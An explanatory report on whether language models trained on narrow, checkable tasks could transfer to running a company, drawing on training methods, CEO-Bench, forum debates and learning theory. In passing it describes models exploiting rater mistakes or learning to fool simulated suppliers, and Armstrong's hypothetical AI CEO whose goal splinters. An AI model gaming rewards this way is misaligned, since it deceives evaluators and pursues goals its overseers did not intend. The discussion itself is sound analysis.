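# Can AI models trained on narrow tasks do jobs they were never trained for, such as CEO, and do them better than people?

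## What is being asked, and why the CEO is the example

Large language models, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn from enormous collections of text and produce text themselves, including answers, essays, computer code and commands that operate other software. Developers have trained them most intensively on short, separate tasks with answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems, programming exercises and everyday tasks on a computer screen. Each of these is a *narrow training task*, which a developer can set and score many times.

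A chief executive officer (CEO) runs a company and answers to its board of directors, a job very different from a narrow task. For a model it is an *unseen role*, meaning a whole job, made up of many kinds of decision over months or years, on which the model had no direct training. Any ability to do it would have to come from *transfer*, which is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. Transfer can also be negative, when training on one task makes a model worse at another. The question of whether transfer could enable a model to run a company, and to do so better than a person, comes from an exchange on an online forum. It depends on a distinction that the AI researcher Richard Ngo drew between training a system for each task and training it to generalise to tasks it has never practised.

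### How developers train a model

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this involves billions or trillions of examples from across the internet and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, classes pretraining as a form of imitation because it pushes the model towards recreating patterns in mostly human-written text.

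Developers then train the model for narrower tasks. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they give it worked examples to imitate, such as a few thousand good replies to customer complaints if they want it to answer complaints. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, they give it problems without worked answers. The model tries each problem, and a program checks whether the attempt earns a reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under that name. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models used a second model, trained to score answers as people would, instead of a checking program.

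*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to build an openly documented family of models called Olmo 3, describes the training system. One part generates attempts at problems, and another adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that successful kinds of attempt become more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the time and electricity. The developers also discarded problems that the model already solved too often, because when nearly every attempt succeeds, the system has almost nothing to compare. The same should be true when every attempt fails. The method therefore needs many problems near the limit of what the model can do, and the model has to attempt them repeatedly.

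*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained first by pretraining, then by fine-tuning, then on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described reinforcement learning as the new major stage of training that emerged in 2025.

Much of this practice now involves acting as well as answering. An *agent* is a model that acts over many steps through tools, such as a terminal, a browser or a company's software. The *harness* is the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and memory. The *environment* is the setting in which the agent acts, with its own observations, permitted actions and rules.

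### Why a CEO is hard to train directly

Karpathy's *Verifiability* lists three conditions for a model to practise a task: it must be possible to start each attempt from scratch, to make a great many attempts, and to reward each one automatically. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* has a more demanding list: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it can rank better solutions above worse ones. A programming exercise with thorough tests does well on nearly all of these. Wei's example at the other extreme is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to evaluate, and a corporate strategy looks much more like the diet than the programming exercise.

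Training a model by imitation needs no reward, but it does need worked examples. For an executive, the valuable part of an example is the reasoning, such as why she turned down an acquisition or what she noticed in a meeting that made her distrust the sales forecast. Companies keep e-mails, minutes and presentations, and a willing executive might add a diary. These record her decisions and sometimes the reasons she gave for them. Most of her thinking is never written down, and a fair amount of it was probably never in words. An AI assistant that worked beside executives for years could gather a better record, though still only of what they said or did in front of it.

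Rewards for the job are few and come late. If chief executives in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, serve eight years on average, about 62 leave each year. Actual counts are close to this estimate. PwC's *Today's CEOs* reports nearly 600 changes of chief executive in the index since 2016, or about 60 a year, and Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) found 59 new appointments in 2025. Russell Reynolds' *Global CEO Turnover Index* reports 30 transitions in the first half of 2026, down from 36 a year earlier.

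The average tenure is less certain than the number of departures. PwC gives roughly 7.5 years for the S&P 500 over the past decade. For 2025 alone, *H2 2025 Equilar CEO Tracker* (Chen, 2026) reports a mean of 7.7 years and a median of 6.2 across a similar set of 500 companies, while the Conference Board release *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* reports 9 years for the S&P 500, up from 7 the year before. Brady (2026) reports 11.8 years for CEOs who left in the first quarter of 2026. With so few departures, a handful of executives who stayed for decades can shift the mean, so eight years is a reasonable but rough figure. An average between 7.5 and 9 years implies 56 to 67 finished tenures a year.

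In *Breaking Barriers*, a small academic experiment, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 40,000 problems from one subject, in batches of 64, using eight chips. At 60 finished CEO tenures a year, the S&P 500 would take more than six centuries to supply 40,000, and each year would supply roughly one batch.

A chief executive's tenure produces many results that a model could learn from, but they are much less informative than a passed test. Five hundred companies publish about 2,000 sets of quarterly results a year, or 40,000 in twenty years. Sales figures, funding rounds and the success or failure of hires would add more. These signals are useful, but a good quarter may reflect the economy, or a product that the previous chief executive approved. Each result also comes from a single attempt, by somebody else, that can't be repeated. A model practising mathematics can try the same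 problem many times and discover which approach works, but nobody can return a company to 2019 so that the model can try a different merger.

An accurate simulator would fix that. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is one of the more elaborate attempts, built to test agents. The agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has at the end. It has 34 tools and a business database of 19 tables. The customers belong to 26 groups with different tastes and budgets, and the agent has to infer what they are willing to pay from cancellations, support data and simulated social media posts. Competitors raise customers' expectations over time, and research spending takes days or weeks to produce results.

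It is a serious piece of work, but it simplifies a great deal. The company's product is a number that stands for quality, and a customer subscribes when that number exceeds the minimum they will accept at the price. The simulator sets the number of new prospects each day by multiplying together factors such as reputation, market saturation, season and social media reaction, applying them to advertising and word of mouth, and drawing a random number around the result. The eight categories of action include pricing, advertising, research and negotiation with large customers, but not hiring a finance director or persuading a board to drop a bad idea. Chen and colleagues write that the agent faces the same challenges as a human CEO, which seems true of only part of the job.

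Language models could play the missing people, and some simulators use them that way. But a supplier played by a language model may reward promises that no real supplier would believe, which Chen and colleagues give as a reason for preferring fixed rules. This distorts test scores, and it would be worse in training because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, so a model could become very good at fooling simulated suppliers. Checking whether a simulator is faithful also requires records of what real companies did and what happened as a result, and those records are scarce.

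Direct training can still be useful, since even an imperfect simulator might teach a model a good deal about cash flow and pricing. But for work that is hard to check automatically, Karpathy sees only two sources of ability, imitation and what he calls the "neural net magic of generalization". Any hope of AI doing most of a CEO's job therefore depends on some mixture of the two.

### How far the ability would have to carry

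People use "generalisation" to describe achievements of very different sizes. Suppose a developer has trained a model to forecast next month's sales for the shops of a supermarket chain. The smallest step is to a *new case*, such as forecasting sales for a shop that was not in the training data. Deciding how much stock that shop should order would be a *new task in the same subject*, because it uses similar figures but requires a decision, and mistakes have different consequences. Reading a supplier's contract to work out what the chain would owe if it ended the contract early would be a *new subject*. The largest step is to a *whole new role*, running the chain.

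The shop is *in-distribution*, since it differs from the training data only in detail. Material that differs in kind is *out-of-distribution*, and there is no sharp line between the two as the tasks progress from the stock order to the contract. Besides involving unfamiliar material, the whole role requires decisions that affect one another. If the executive cuts prices in March, she has less to spend on refurbishment in June, and in September she must notice if the cut was a mistake. She also has to choose which problems to work on, whereas in forecasting exercises the problems are given. Researchers measure a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. A high score on hundreds of short business questions would therefore be evidence about how a model handles new tasks and subjects, but only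 indirect evidence about whether it could do the whole role.

Any large model has also probably had some training relevant to business. A collection of text from across the internet will almost certainly contain management books, business-school case studies, company filings, interviews with founders and employees' complaints about their bosses. The model has therefore studied management roughly as a well-read graduate has, without having held the job. Some of this material is slanted, because executives tend to explain their decisions after they know the results, and lawyers review company filings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that public knowledge of how most advanced models are developed is limited, so outsiders can rarely say exactly what a model was trained on, or whether that included business simulations. "Untrained" is best read as a matter of degree, and an unseen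 role as one in which the model has had neither rewarded practice at the whole job nor a set of worked examples of it.

A model might manage an untrained task in three ways, and a good result alone doesn't show which it used. It might *recall* what it read in training. Asked how to respond to a price war, it could repeat standard textbook advice, which will work if the situation is a standard one. It might *recombine* skills it learned for other purposes. The agent in CEO-Bench works by writing programs and querying a database, so practice at programming helps it run a company, even though nobody designed the programming exercises for that. Or it might *learn during the task*. NovaMind exists only in the simulator, so the agent can't have read what its customers will pay. It has to change something and see which customers cancel.

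This last kind of learning can happen with the model's weights fixed, through *in-context learning*, in which the model learns a task from its current input, including any notes the harness has kept for it. *Continual learning* is more ambitious. It means improving lastingly from experience on the job after the main training has ended. Human executives do this routinely, and should be better at the job in year four than in year one. A model in charge of a company would depend more on this third route the more unusual the company was. Recall might be enough for much of the work of running a chain of laundrettes. It would help less in a firm whose product has no precedent, where late feedback would hamper learning on the job as it hampers training.

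### Better than whom

The claim that a model would do the job "better than a human" needs a *human baseline*, the measured performance of specified people on the same task under specified conditions. "Better than a human" can mean four different claims.

The weakest sense of "better than people" is that the model beats the average person. Most people have never run a company and would presumably run a large one badly, so beating them is weak evidence that a board should be interested. Beating a working professional means more, but it matters which professional. A model could forecast better than a company's finance analyst and read contracts faster than its lawyer, but still be unable to decide which of them to overrule, as the chief executive must.

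The model can also be compared with the incumbent, the person who actually has the job. The incumbent was chosen by a board and knows the company's staff, customers and past disputes. This comparison would matter most to shareholders, but it is also the hardest to make, because a company cannot live through the same three years under two different leaders. Simulators avoid this problem by running the same company many times. They also allow a comparison with a *rule-based baseline*, a fixed policy that makes decisions without a language model. If a few lines of fixed rules do as well as the model, the model's success is little evidence of judgement.

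The remaining claim is that the model gets equal results at lower cost. Median pay for an S&P 500 chief executive reached $16.5 million, according to 2025 filings cited by Fortune (2026), which is small compared with the value of the decisions a chief executive makes. At a company with $2 billion in annual profit, a model that lowered profit by one per cent would lose the owners $20 million while saving $16.5 million in pay, even before the costs of computing and human supervision. The comparison is different for a firm of ten people that could never afford a professional manager, because the model would only have to do better than an owner who does the accounts in their spare time.

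## Arguments for and against transfer to jobs like CEO

### One general system or many specialised ones

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) distinguishes two ways of building AI that does well at many tasks. In the *task-based approach*, developers optimise a system for each task separately. In the *generalisation-based approach*, they build a system that can do new tasks with little or no specific training, by drawing on what it learned from other tasks. Ngo expects AI to become able to do jobs like CEO through generalisation.

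The argument for transfer is roughly that a CEO's job supplies too few attempts and examples for direct training, but a general enough learner can do work it never practised. Humans can run airlines, for example, even though evolution shaped their brains for life in small bands of foragers. So if AI comes to do a CEO's job, it will probably do so by generalising from other tasks.

The claims about data look sound. The human example is weaker support than it seems, because it shows that some kind of learner can do jobs it was never trained for, but language models may not be that kind. People also spend decades learning before they become CEOs.

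The argument also assumes that one system has to do the whole job. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned that in *Reframing superintelligence* (2019), which proposes a model of AI development called Comprehensive AI Services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. In a company, one service might forecast sales, another might read contracts and a third might compare possible acquisitions. Drexler expects automation to proceed task by task and perhaps become comprehensive. On this view, AI could take over most of a chief executive's work without any single system doing the whole job.

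Even if a CEO's job is divided into narrower tasks, somebody has to notice when the sales forecast and the acquisition plan rest on contradictory assumptions, and decide which to believe. A service built to do that coordinating would face the same shortage of examples as a model trained to be CEO. Drexler can answer that people would keep this part of the job. That answer is coherent, and the arrangement might even be better, but the AI would not have replaced the chief executive. Owners who want a business that makes money with almost no supervision would still have a reason to pay for a system that does the whole job.

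*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report left the impression that developers would train a new model for each task in the economy, but in practice the same model can now read contracts and forecast sales. Drexler's later account, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services, which fits foundation models better. It also brings him closer to Ngo. If one broadly trained model supplies most of the services, those services already rely heavily on generalisation, and the remaining disagreement is about whether any AI has to generalise to the coordinating role.

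### Whether founders' records would be enough

This report's question comes from a forum exchange that began as an argument about AI safety. In *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, Dearnaley (2025) proposed teaching models good behaviour through labelled examples during pretraining. He distrusts reinforcement learning for this because a model rewarded by a rater will learn to exploit the rater's mistakes. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that reinforcement learning might be the only way to get very capable systems. His example was an AI that thinks of an original business, founds it and grows it to $1 billion in annual revenue over several years, with no human help.

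Dearnaley thought that examples could replace rewards even for jobs like CEO. A developer would sort records of behaviour into "good enough" and "not good enough", train the model to predict both kinds along with their labels, and then ask it for the good kind. Byrnes asked where the records would come from. If a business is original, Byrnes argued, nobody has run one like it, so the model must by definition work outside its training distribution.

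Dearnaley then imagined a transcript of every thought, word, e-mail and action of a successful founder over several years. He conceded that the business results during those years would not alone provide enough rewards for reinforcement learning. But he said developers could also train a model to imitate the transcript, after adding comments that suggested better choices where the founder had acted unwisely. Byrnes doubted that this would produce an autonomous founder, and thought such a complete record was impossible anyway. He pointed out that Jeff Bezos founded and ran Amazon without training on any such dataset or practising on millions of earlier companies.

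The Bezos example shows that not every learner needs a library of founders' thoughts to learn to build a company, since a human brain can do it without one. But Byrnes doesn't find this encouraging for language models. He thinks the brain does it through a kind of reinforcement learning in which it constantly judges whether its own ideas are promising, and he expects AI developers to keep trying other methods until one works.

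The Bezos example also has a selection problem, which neither of them raises. Many people start companies, most of which stay small or fail, and we pick out Bezos because his succeeded. His success is good evidence that human abilities *can* carry over to founding a huge company, but much weaker evidence that they usually do. In a fair comparison, the models would get as many attempts as people have had.

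By the end Dearnaley agreed that the transcripts were impractical, and said this had been part of his point. He suggested that developers might instead build an assistant or adviser to chief executives first, and use it to gather the data for an automated CEO. Or they might train "something so capable that it can generalize from more tractable training tasks" and do the job better than a human, even though it was never specifically trained for it.

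An AI adviser would still lack any information that executives kept to themselves, but a widely used one would collect far more data. If ten thousand managers used it every day, it would record more business decisions in a year than the S&P 500 has had changes of chief executive in a century, and would do so before anyone knew the results. However, the results of large decisions would arrive no sooner, and most of the data would describe executives who were using an adviser. Advisers would therefore provide more imitation data and a better starting point, but the final step to the CEO's job would still require some generalisation.

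### Judgement where nothing can be checked

During the same exchange, Byrnes invented a chess variant in which rooks and bishops move at most four squares, and offered it as a task that only reinforcement learning could master. Another participant replied that an older chess engine would probably beat any human at it once someone edited the engine's rules and lowered the values it assigns to rooks and bishops. Byrnes conceded the example. The engine's skill carries over because it searches through future positions, and the new rules determine exactly what those positions are.

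Byrnes argues that law, military strategy and business lack the automatic checks available in chess and mathematics. A chess program can detect checkmate, and a *proof assistant*, a program that verifies formal proofs, can confirm that each step is valid. A model can therefore generate attempts, keep the ones that pass and improve well beyond its examples. Yet people built most of mathematics before proof assistants existed, because they could tell whether an idea made sense and was coherent. Byrnes calls this ability *discernment* and stresses that it improves with use even when nobody supplies the answers. He concludes that open-ended progress in a field like business requires a learner that generates ideas, selects among them by its own judgement, and retains and builds on those it selects. He did not think that the models available when he wrote did all of this to any significant degree.

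An obvious reply is that bankruptcy does provide a test of business decisions. Byrnes considers a version of this and answers that real-world results are necessary, but it takes discernment to learn from them and decide what to try next. Some scientists learn far more than others from the same number of experiments because they choose better ones. The same seems true of executives. A chief executive can attempt perhaps a handful of large acquisitions, so she has to reject most of the bad ones without trying them.

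Recent training methods are a test of the argument, because developers hoped that models trained on problems with known answers would also reason better about other problems. Byrnes accepts that this happened to some extent for new problems in science and mathematics. He also mentions, as hearsay, that the models became slightly worse at poetry. Later sections describe experiments that measure this kind of transfer properly.

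Developers can also use a language model as the judge, which gives them a score for a business plan or a negotiating letter without any exact check. That weakens the claim that training needs a perfect external judge. But Dearnaley's complaint about raters applies here too, since a model trained without data on how five-year strategies turned out may overrate many of them. This kind of training could plausibly make models better at drafting plans, because the judge's training data includes many good and bad examples. For an original strategy, the score would largely measure how persuasive the plan is to another model. So I would keep a weaker form of Byrnes's argument, that it is still very hard to get an accurate score for something nobody has tried, even though some score is now easy to get in almost any field.

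### Whether models generalise worse than people

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the best-known recent case against transfer in November 2025. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why models did well on difficult tests while their economic effect lagged. A model might solve a hard programming problem but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

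Sutskever suspects that companies, perhaps without meaning to, base their reinforcement learning tasks on the tests on which they want to look good. If the models also generalise poorly, they will do well on tests and disappoint elsewhere. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks that models are like a more extreme version of the first.

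The analogy doesn't isolate the cause of the difference between the two students. The one who needed only 100 hours may be more talented, and the extra practice may not have harmed the other. When the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what the talented student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever answered that such people have "it", which doesn't explain the difference. His comparison of how much data people and models see is more informative. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of what a model sees in pretraining, and knows much less, but does not make some of the mistakes that models make.

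Sutskever also suggests that models might be missing a *value function*, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it has finished. A chess player, for example, knows that losing a piece was bad without playing on to the end. Sutskever recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man stayed articulate and could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions may be part of the human value function. This is close to Byrnes's discernment, and a CEO needs it more than most people because the final results of her decisions take so long to arrive. Sutskever adds that a model could learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly, but a model that learned a CEO's job slowly could ruin several companies in the process.

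Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more optimistic about the existing methods. He argues that broad reinforcement learning will make models generalise, as broad pretraining did. Language models became general when developers trained them on a wide range of text instead of narrow collections, and developers are now extending reinforcement learning from mathematics and code to many other tasks. This breadth may also produce generalisation, in which case nobody would need to build a training environment for every job.

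Extrapolating from pretraining to reinforcement learning seems reasonable to me, but the two differ in one important way. Sutskever points out that developers didn't have to choose their data for pretraining, because they used nearly everything, and what people had written already covered much of what people do. In reinforcement learning, somebody has to design each environment. A thousand environments that each last an afternoon may cover very different subjects and still include no example of dealing with the consequences of a decision for three years. Patel describes an alternative, which is that researchers could look for a method that learns from one environment and improves at something else, instead of adding more environments.

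In Liron's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026, Byrnes said that language models get their power mainly by imitating what people did in similar situations, and that they struggle more the further they get from anything in their data. He admitted that if he had made a firm forecast, he would probably have been surprised by how much they could now do. He has stopped saying that they will "plateau", because he expects them to keep improving in some respects while never matching people in others.

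Byrnes's host replied that novelty was no longer much of a barrier if models could program almost anything. Byrnes answered that so much code exists that almost any program resembles something in the training data. That may be true, but if every success is taken as proof that the task wasn't novel, no result could count against his claim. It would be fairer to decide how unusual a company is before the model runs it. A model that handles novelty poorly could also still manage the more routine parts of a CEO's job.

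### Learning on the job

The arguments above assume that a model must be able to do the job when it starts, which is more than anyone asks of people. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces a passage of the Sutskever interview in which he observes that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. Even a superintelligent fifteen-year-old would be an eager student who did not yet know very much. If that is right, an AI could become a good chief executive without transferring the whole skill in advance, but it would need to transfer the ability to learn the job.

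Patel doubts that current models can replace workers mainly because they lack this ability. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he rejects the common excuse that companies are just slow to adopt new technology, and says the models lack the capabilities needed for broad economic value. His inference could be wrong, since a company may have legal or security reasons to keep a capable system away from its accounts, but it is a fair challenge to anyone who blames every disappointing result on slow adoption.

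Byrnes says a model can't make up for this by keeping notes, at least when it has to learn new ideas deeply. His clearest argument, in the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, concerns a model whose training data contains no linear algebra or anything that depends on it. He predicts that even with several linear algebra textbooks in its input, the model would fail at difficult questions that the books do not answer.

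His reason is that a model's weights stay the same while it writes. It writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time, and for each token it passes the input through a fixed number of layers. To understand eigenvectors, it must first understand matrices and matrix multiplication. If none of this is in the weights, it has to build up all of it within those layers, then do so again for the next token. Notes do not help, he argues, because the model could not understand a note about eigenvectors either. By contrast, a student who spends weeks with the same books changes her brain, so a page that meant nothing in the first week makes sense in the fourth.

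The best reply in that discussion is that a model can carry its conclusions forward in written text. After working something out in its later layers, it can write an explanation in terms it already understands, and its early layers can use that explanation when it reads the text back. Reinforcement learning could reward notes that turn out to be useful. The respondent agreed that current models are bad at this and that the process might be very inefficient, but thought it plausible that further scaling would make it work. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so the disagreement still rests on intuition about what the layers can do.

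How well notes work in a company depends a good deal on whether the new knowledge resembles linear algebra, and most of it probably doesn't. "Our largest customer pays late and the sales director hides it" is new information, but it involves only familiar concepts, so a model can use it as soon as it reads it. Other knowledge is harder to separate into individual facts. Byrnes notes that models tend to fail in unusual private codebases with many interdependent parts, and a large company with forty years of habits and personal conflicts is somewhat similar. I therefore expect notes to work better in a small or conventional firm. Later sections describe how agents with memory perform.

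Researchers also disagree about how long the problem will last. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Both are informed, but they work for a company that benefits if they are right, and neither remark included the evidence. One published step, cited by a participant in the linear algebra discussion, is a method from the company Sakana that uses a second network to quickly turn a document into a small update to a model's weights. Byrnes does not count this as the kind of continual learning he means.

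If somebody does solve continual learning, AI could have a strong advantage over people. Patel imagines human-like intelligences that copy themselves and merge what each has learned, and Ngo considers groups of AIs that duplicate and learn from one another. Copies of a model could run a thousand companies and pool the lessons, whereas a human chief executive has only one career to learn from. But a board would also find it harder to know what it had hired, because the system might behave differently months after passing the board's tests. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many current methods of evaluating and aligning models assume that the model stays the same.

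### When the ability carries over and the goal does not

So far "transfer" has meant transfer of ability. Stuart Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution* describes an AI chief executive whose ability does transfer. Its developers train it to maximise the company's share value, using examples of good and bad decisions and the price changes that followed. Armstrong sets aside crude failures, such as hacking the stock ticker, and considers a stranger one.

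The AI switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, and hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting. Everything then goes as the AI planned. The public is disgusted, the government bans further production and the company closes for good, but the shareholders now own the only such bears in existence. The bears are attentive companions, manage their owners' social media accounts brilliantly and bring them prestige.

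Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when concepts that used to go together no longer do in a new situation. In training, a higher share price always came with a benefit to shareholders, so the examples never showed which of them the AI should pursue. With the bears, the two no longer go together. The bears also raise a moral question that the designers never considered, and Armstrong deliberately makes the answer unclear. He says he would need to think about it and learn more. He believes people usually extend their values to new cases in ways that are at least not stupid, and that an AI would have to learn to do the same.

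The plan involving the bears is probably absurdly elaborate, since an AI that wanted to please shareholders would just buy back shares. But it is easy to construct ordinary versions. For example, an AI trained on quarterly profits might cut maintenance if the resulting failures would only appear after six years. Dearnaley offers a more substantial reply. He accepts that any model may go wrong outside its training data, but says that more capable models, which understand the world better, have tended to cope better. He would also train them to assume that drastic steps into unfamiliar territory are harmful until shown otherwise. This might work, but it would make the AI somewhat less original, and originality is the reason a company would want an AI founder.

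The example also makes it harder to claim that an AI does the job better than a person. The AI in Armstrong's story is among the worst chief executives in history when judged by share price, though some of its shareholders might disagree with that assessment.

### What surveyed experts expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the largest survey of AI researchers on this subject, with 2,778 respondents in late 2023. The combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast for *occupations* was much later, with an even chance only by 2116 that people could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

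Both questions were about what would be feasible, so slow adoption cannot explain the 69 years between the answers. An occupation is largely made of tasks, and a machine that could do all of them should be able to do the job. Perhaps the respondents felt, as Drexler's critics do, that a job involves more than the tasks it can be divided into. Or perhaps the word "occupation" made them picture a person who would be hard to replace. I would not put much weight on the exact dates, which the respondents gave before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had transformed the leading models. Patel, who is sceptical about current systems, wrote at the end of 2025 that he expected AI with fully human-like abilities within a decade or two.

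## What mathematical results say about transfer and about surpassing one's teachers

Byrnes and Amodei disagree about how far a model's abilities will extend beyond its training, but neither offers a calculation. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from data, has some results on transfer and a few on learners that outdo the people they imitate. These results concern learners much simpler than a large language model, but they show exactly what transfer depends on.

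### A limit on how badly transfer can go

The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns *binary classification*, in which a rule gives each case one of two answers. Suppose a developer has trained a model to sort a supermarket chain's supplier contracts into those that are safe to sign and those that need a lawyer, and now wants to use it at a hospital. The supermarket contracts are the *source* and the hospital contracts are the *target*. The developer knows the right answers for the source but has few or none for the target. The theorem limits how often the model can be wrong at the hospital:

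target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is the share of supermarket contracts that the model sorts wrongly. Each rule the model could have learned has one error rate at the supermarket and another at the hospital, and λ (lambda) is the smallest sum of the two that any of these rules achieves. If λ is large, no single rule works well in both places, so training on the supermarket's contracts is unlikely to teach the model to sort the hospital's.

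The divergence measures how much the disagreement between two rules can change from one place to the other. Two rules the model could have learned might give different answers on 10% of supermarket contracts but 30% of hospital contracts, perhaps because only one of them uses clauses about patient data. That is a gap of 20 percentage points, and the divergence is twice the largest such gap for any pair of rules the model could have learned. The full theorem holds with high probability and includes a term for sampling error, which becomes small when the developer has enough contracts from both places.

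Suppose the source error is 0.05, half the divergence is 0.20, and the best shared rule is wrong about 1% of contracts in each place, so λ is 0.02. The limit is then 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.27. The proof starts at the supermarket, where the model is wrong about 5% of contracts and the shared rule about 1%, so they disagree about at most 6%. Moving to the hospital can raise their disagreement by at most 20 percentage points, to 26%. The shared rule is wrong about 1% of hospital contracts, so the model is wrong about at most 27%.

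The 27% is an upper bound, and the true figure could still be 5% or lower. The divergence is calculated from the worst pair of rules, and the rule the model actually learned may handle patient-data clauses well, so a large bound does not prove that the model will fail. Ben-David and colleagues tried an approximate version of the bound on classifiers that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative. With books or DVDs as the source and clothing as the target, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, so the bound allowed an error rate worse than guessing. They caution that these values should not be read as the true error. The bound still indicated which sources would do worse, since classifiers trained on products more distant from clothing made more mistakes on clothing reviews.

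The problem is worse for modern networks. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) describe the earlier guarantees for deep networks as vacuous in practice. Their own bound is much tighter, but it requires unlabelled examples from the new setting and an extra condition, which they find almost always holds in practice.

### Why nobody can calculate it for a chief executive

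Calculating λ requires the right answers for the target, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those would have no need for transfer. They could ignore λ for the reviews because "excellent" is praise whatever the product. It is much less clear that a good rule for fixing software is also a good rule for mergers, and nobody has a list of mergers labeled with the right decisions.

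Estimating the divergence requires only a sample of the situations a chief executive will face, without the answers, but even that sample is hard to get. Many of those situations are never written down, and which ones she faces depends on her earlier decisions.

λ and the divergence also trade off against each other. A learner that can represent more rules is more likely to have one that works in both places, so λ falls. But it also has more pairs of rules that might behave differently in the two places, so the divergence rises. A large language model can represent a rule that always distinguishes a programming exercise from a board paper, which is enough to raise half the divergence to its maximum of 1. The theorem then does not rule out the model being wrong about everything. It would not rule this out for a lawyer who becomes a chief executive either, yet some lawyers do well in that job.

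The theorem still helps separate the ways transfer can fail. A model may have learned its training task badly, it may meet unfamiliar cases, or the right answer may have changed. The right answer can change without any visible warning. Two markets could have identical sales figures even though customers in one see a price cut as a bargain and customers in the other see it as a sign of poor quality. A model that was always right about price cuts in the first market would always be wrong in the second. The source error and the divergence would both be zero, but λ would be 1.

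*On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows by counterexample that, contrary to a common belief, transfer can fail even when a model does well in the source setting and its internal features look the same in both settings. In a newer approach, described in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the learner receives unlabelled examples from the new setting and must either produce a rule with low error or reject the examples as too different. A board would want a model that could reject situations too unfamiliar for it to handle, but no test that looks only at the sales figures could detect the change in what a price cut means.

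### What variety in the training tasks adds

The bound above compares one source with one target, whereas developers train models on many tasks, and Amodei's case for transfer depends on the number and variety of those tasks. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020) analyse this many-task case in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*. They assume that all the tasks share a *representation*, which turns raw information into a few useful features, and that each task has its own small rule for turning those features into an answer. In a company, the features might be how short of cash it is, how loyal its customers are and how much the staff trust the management. Decisions about a price cut and a pay freeze would then use the same features but weigh them differently.

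The learner works out the representation from the training tasks, then learns the new task's small rule from some fresh examples. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, its extra error on the new task, compared with the best possible rule, is at most about

(1/ν) × √[(C(H) + t × C(F)) / (n × t)] + √[C(F) / m]

Here *t* is the number of training tasks, *n* is the number of examples per task, and *m* is the number of fresh examples of the new task. C(H) is the complexity of the shared representation, and C(F) is the complexity of the small rule. ν (nu) is the diversity of the training tasks, meaning how well they jointly cover the features a new task may need.

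With enough training data, the first part nearly disappears, and the learner needs only enough fresh examples to learn the small rule. In one simple case that Tripuraneni and colleagues work out, if 10,000 raw measurements reduce to 10 features, the number of fresh examples needed is proportional to 10 instead of 10,000.

That saving disappears if ν is close to zero. Suppose every training task depended on cash and customers, and none on whether the staff trusted the management. The learner could then be completely wrong about staff trust without making any mistakes in training. It would fail at a new task that depended on trust, however many more examples of the same training tasks it saw. For the disagreement about broad reinforcement learning, this means that the number of training environments matters less than whether together they cover everything the new job depends on.

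Programming exercises probably cover keeping track of a plan and noticing that it has failed, but not getting a sales director to admit bad news. Pretraining counts too, though, and predicting the next line of a resignation letter depends on understanding staff trust. Training may therefore cover much more than a list of reinforcement learning tasks suggests. Nobody has a complete list of the components of a chief executive's job, so nobody can measure ν for it.

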